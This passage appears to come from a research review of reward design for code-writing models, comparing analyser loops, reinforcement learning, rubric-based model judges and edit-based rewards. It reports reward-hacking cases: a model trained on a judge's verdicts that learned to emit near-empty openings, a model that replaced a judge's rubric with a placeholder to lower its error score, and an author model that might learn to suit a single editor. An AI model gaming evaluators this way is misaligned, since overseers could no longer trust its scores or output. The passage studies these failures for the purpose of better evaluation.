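| Single answer | 21.4 / 4.30 | 29.2 / 3.55 | 26.5 / 3.74 | 28.9 / 3.96 |
| Best of four | 15.3 / 4.73 | 21.8 / 3.92 | 19.2 / 4.48 | 20.7 / 4.27 |
| Analyser loop | 7.8 / 4.53 | 11.3 / 3.75 | 10.2 / 3.94 | 10.8 / 3.84 |
| Reinforcement learning | | | 12.9 / 4.51 | 14.0 / 4.44 |

The analyser loop, which fixes the issues that analysers report, removed 61% to 63% of the issues found in a single answer. It left about half as many issues as best-of-n, which chooses among whole programs, yet the judge scored its code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than best-of-n's on all four models. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also scored it significantly lower on three of the four. The loop's code still scored higher than a single answer on three models.

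Reinforcement learning also reduced the number of issues, but the judge's scores didn't fall. The trained Gemma 4 31B scored 0.03 points higher than best-of-n, well within the margin of error, and the trained Gemma 4 26B scored 0.17 points higher. Both the loop and the reward included tests, so the tests alone can't explain why the loop's code scored lower. Perhaps the trained model writes the whole program differently to avoid an issue, while in the loop the model patches code it has already written.

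Two people also rated a sample of the programs from 1 to 5. Compared with best-of-n, their average rating was 0.14 points lower for the analyser loop and 0.07 higher for reinforcement learning. Both differences are within the margin of error of about 0.26, so the human ratings don't show a difference in either case. They are also consistent with the first judge's ratings, which averaged 0.34 points lower for the loop, because that figure is within 0.26 of the human raters' 0.14. The raters were Kadam and a colleague, but neither knew which method had produced which program.

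Training on the combined reward may still have made the model worse at some programming problems. The trained Gemma 4 31B solved 88.3% of HumanEval+, an older set of programming problems, compared with 96.1% for a single answer from the original model. There was no significant loss on programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Kadam suspects that the original model had seen HumanEval+ problems during training, or that its score was so close to the maximum that any change was likely to be a drop.

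Kadam left out a quality-only reward because of the empty programs that Yao and colleagues had seen, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tests contributed. It also doesn't show how judges would score code from a model trained to please them, because this model was trained on tests and analysers. The judges' scores were useful because they played no part in the reward. Only 15 of the 124 training studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality that they weren't trying to improve. In CodeUltraFeedback, one of the reviewed studies that used a model judge, GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and graded the results.

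### Rubrics as rewards

Several projects in 2026 used model judges with rubrics to train models that write code. *PrismaCoder* (2026) covers programs with visual output. A judge scores both the code and the picture it produces, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages. A program that fails to run or display anything gets zero, so the model can't earn a reward for empty code. However, a program that runs can still be hard to change.

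The framework for training coding agents in *Orchard* (2026) has a seven-part rubric. One part, worth 0.15 of the total, measures whether the patch is small, fixes the underlying cause and stays within files that the agent has read. The other six, worth 0.85 together, cover how well the agent tested its own work, including whether a wrong patch would have failed those tests. If each part is scored from 0 to 1, an agent could write a sprawling patch, test it perfectly and get 0.85.

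That weighting gives a model little incentive to polish its code for the judge, but it also rewards good design only weakly. The preference for small patches could discourage an agent from removing nearby duplicated logic. Scores for fix quality and most of the testing criteria rose during training, but they came from the same rubric as the reward, so they can't show whether the judge was becoming more lenient.

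In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent studies a project and writes a rubric for the task, and a judge uses the rubric to choose among finished patches. The paper leaves rubric-based training to future work and lists reward hacking among the problems to solve first.

Two reported failures support this caution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an experiment, unrelated to code, in which a model trained on a judge's verdicts ended up writing little more than openings such as "Solution", because the judge kept accepting them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a failure that required no training. A model was rewriting a judge's instructions for rating code quality, to bring the judge's ratings closer to reference scores, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings,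 so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the 4s and 5s the judge had been giving.

Wahi also reports that the judges gave too much credit for good names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the code ran. The remedy was to let mechanical checks overrule the judge but never the reverse. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, similarly advises that when agents are trained to fix bugs, the main reward should come from running the project's tests, and learned preferences should play only a supporting role. This works well for faults that tests can detect, but an unnecessary layer usually breaks no test, so the judge's opinion would still decide whether it earned a reward.

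### What developers say about over-engineering

Some companies that train coding models have said publicly that their models write too much code or have described efforts to prevent it. Cognition trained SWE-1.5, which preceded the SWE-1.7 and SWE-2 models described above, to write "clean, maintainable code". According to the company, this meant less verbose output and fewer unnecessary error-handling blocks. Cosine, another developer of coding models, subtracts points during reinforcement learning for over-engineering, dead code, new logic that duplicates existing functions, and departures from a project's conventions, even if the model completes the task.

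Cosine's penalty for duplication directly addresses the problem in `price_cut`, provided the detector recognises the same rules when they are written differently. The penalty for departing from conventions is less clearly useful, because a project's conventions may be part of what makes its code hard to change. Both descriptions come from companies with products to sell, and neither includes a measurement of how easy the resulting code is to maintain.

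Anthropic's advice on Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest admission, though the available accounts are second-hand. In *Official Claude Prompting*, a newsletter guide to the company's advice, prosperinai warns that the model tends to create extra files, add needless abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, an entry in an online prompt library, reproduces instructions it attributes to Anthropic, which tell the model not to tidy the code around a bug fix or handle errors that can't happen.

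This advice is about a year old. According to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, in 2026 Anthropic removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding tool for newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The newer models evidently need less guidance, but a model can do well on a coding evaluation and still write unnecessary layers.

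These statements show that developers have seen over-engineering, but they don't show that training on judges' preferences caused it. Models may also learn the habit from large commercial projects in their training data, where extra layers are common. Rewards for passing tests could contribute too, because when the tests are hidden, handling every conceivable error is a sensible way to avoid failing them.

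### Rewards from later changes

No published study appears to have trained a model on judges' preferences between programs and then measured how hard the model's code was to change. Researchers have measured later changes to code written by agents, but they did not vary the reward used to train those agents.

Two of these studies suggest that how code behaves may matter more than how it looks. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes 100 sequences of changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier work. Maintenance was harder when the agent started from its own work, because its earlier changes had left tests failing, not because the code was harder to work with.

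*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) covers four models on four benchmarks. Agents tended to solve fewer follow-up tasks when they built on an agent's patch than on a human's, although the effect varied by model and type of task. Static metrics didn't explain the difference well. The clearest sign of trouble in the code was a subtle change in behaviour that the first patch introduced.

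If these results hold more widely, rewarding models for keeping every existing test passing would prevent much of the harm, and a judge's opinion of the design would matter less. But both studies cover short sequences of changes, and duplicated logic or needless layers may take longer to cause problems.

The closest thing to a reward based on later changes comes from *CROCODIL* (2026), which trains a model to edit functions that another model has written. The training data start from 9,150 functions in 388 projects, together with changes that developers later made to them. The reward for an edit is

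reward = 0.2 × builds + 0.4 × old tests passed + 0.4 × new tests passed

The old tests are the ones the function passed before the edit, and the new tests are the ones it failed. An edit that passes all the new tests but breaks half of the old ones gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8. Leaving the function unchanged gets 0.6, because it still builds and passes all the old tests.

This reward teaches a model to make changes safely, but not to write code that others can change. To teach that, a developer could keep the editing model fixed and give the reward to the author of the original code:

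reward = 0 if the original program fails its tests; otherwise, the average success of several later edits

For the discount calculator, the editor might make two separate changes to the original code of each version, one to add a student discount and one to cap the combined discount. A version that calculated the total in both the checkout and the invoice would lose points whenever the editor failed to update one of them. A judge's preference for factories would not affect the reward.

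This would take a lot of computation. With 16 answers per task and five edits to each, every task would need 80 editing runs, each followed by tests. The author could also learn to suit one editor, perhaps by leaving comments that help only that model, or to prepare for the kinds of change that are common in training. A developer could check for this by keeping a second editor and some kinds of change out of training. If the new code was easier to change only for the original editor, the author would have learned to suit that editor rather than to design better code.
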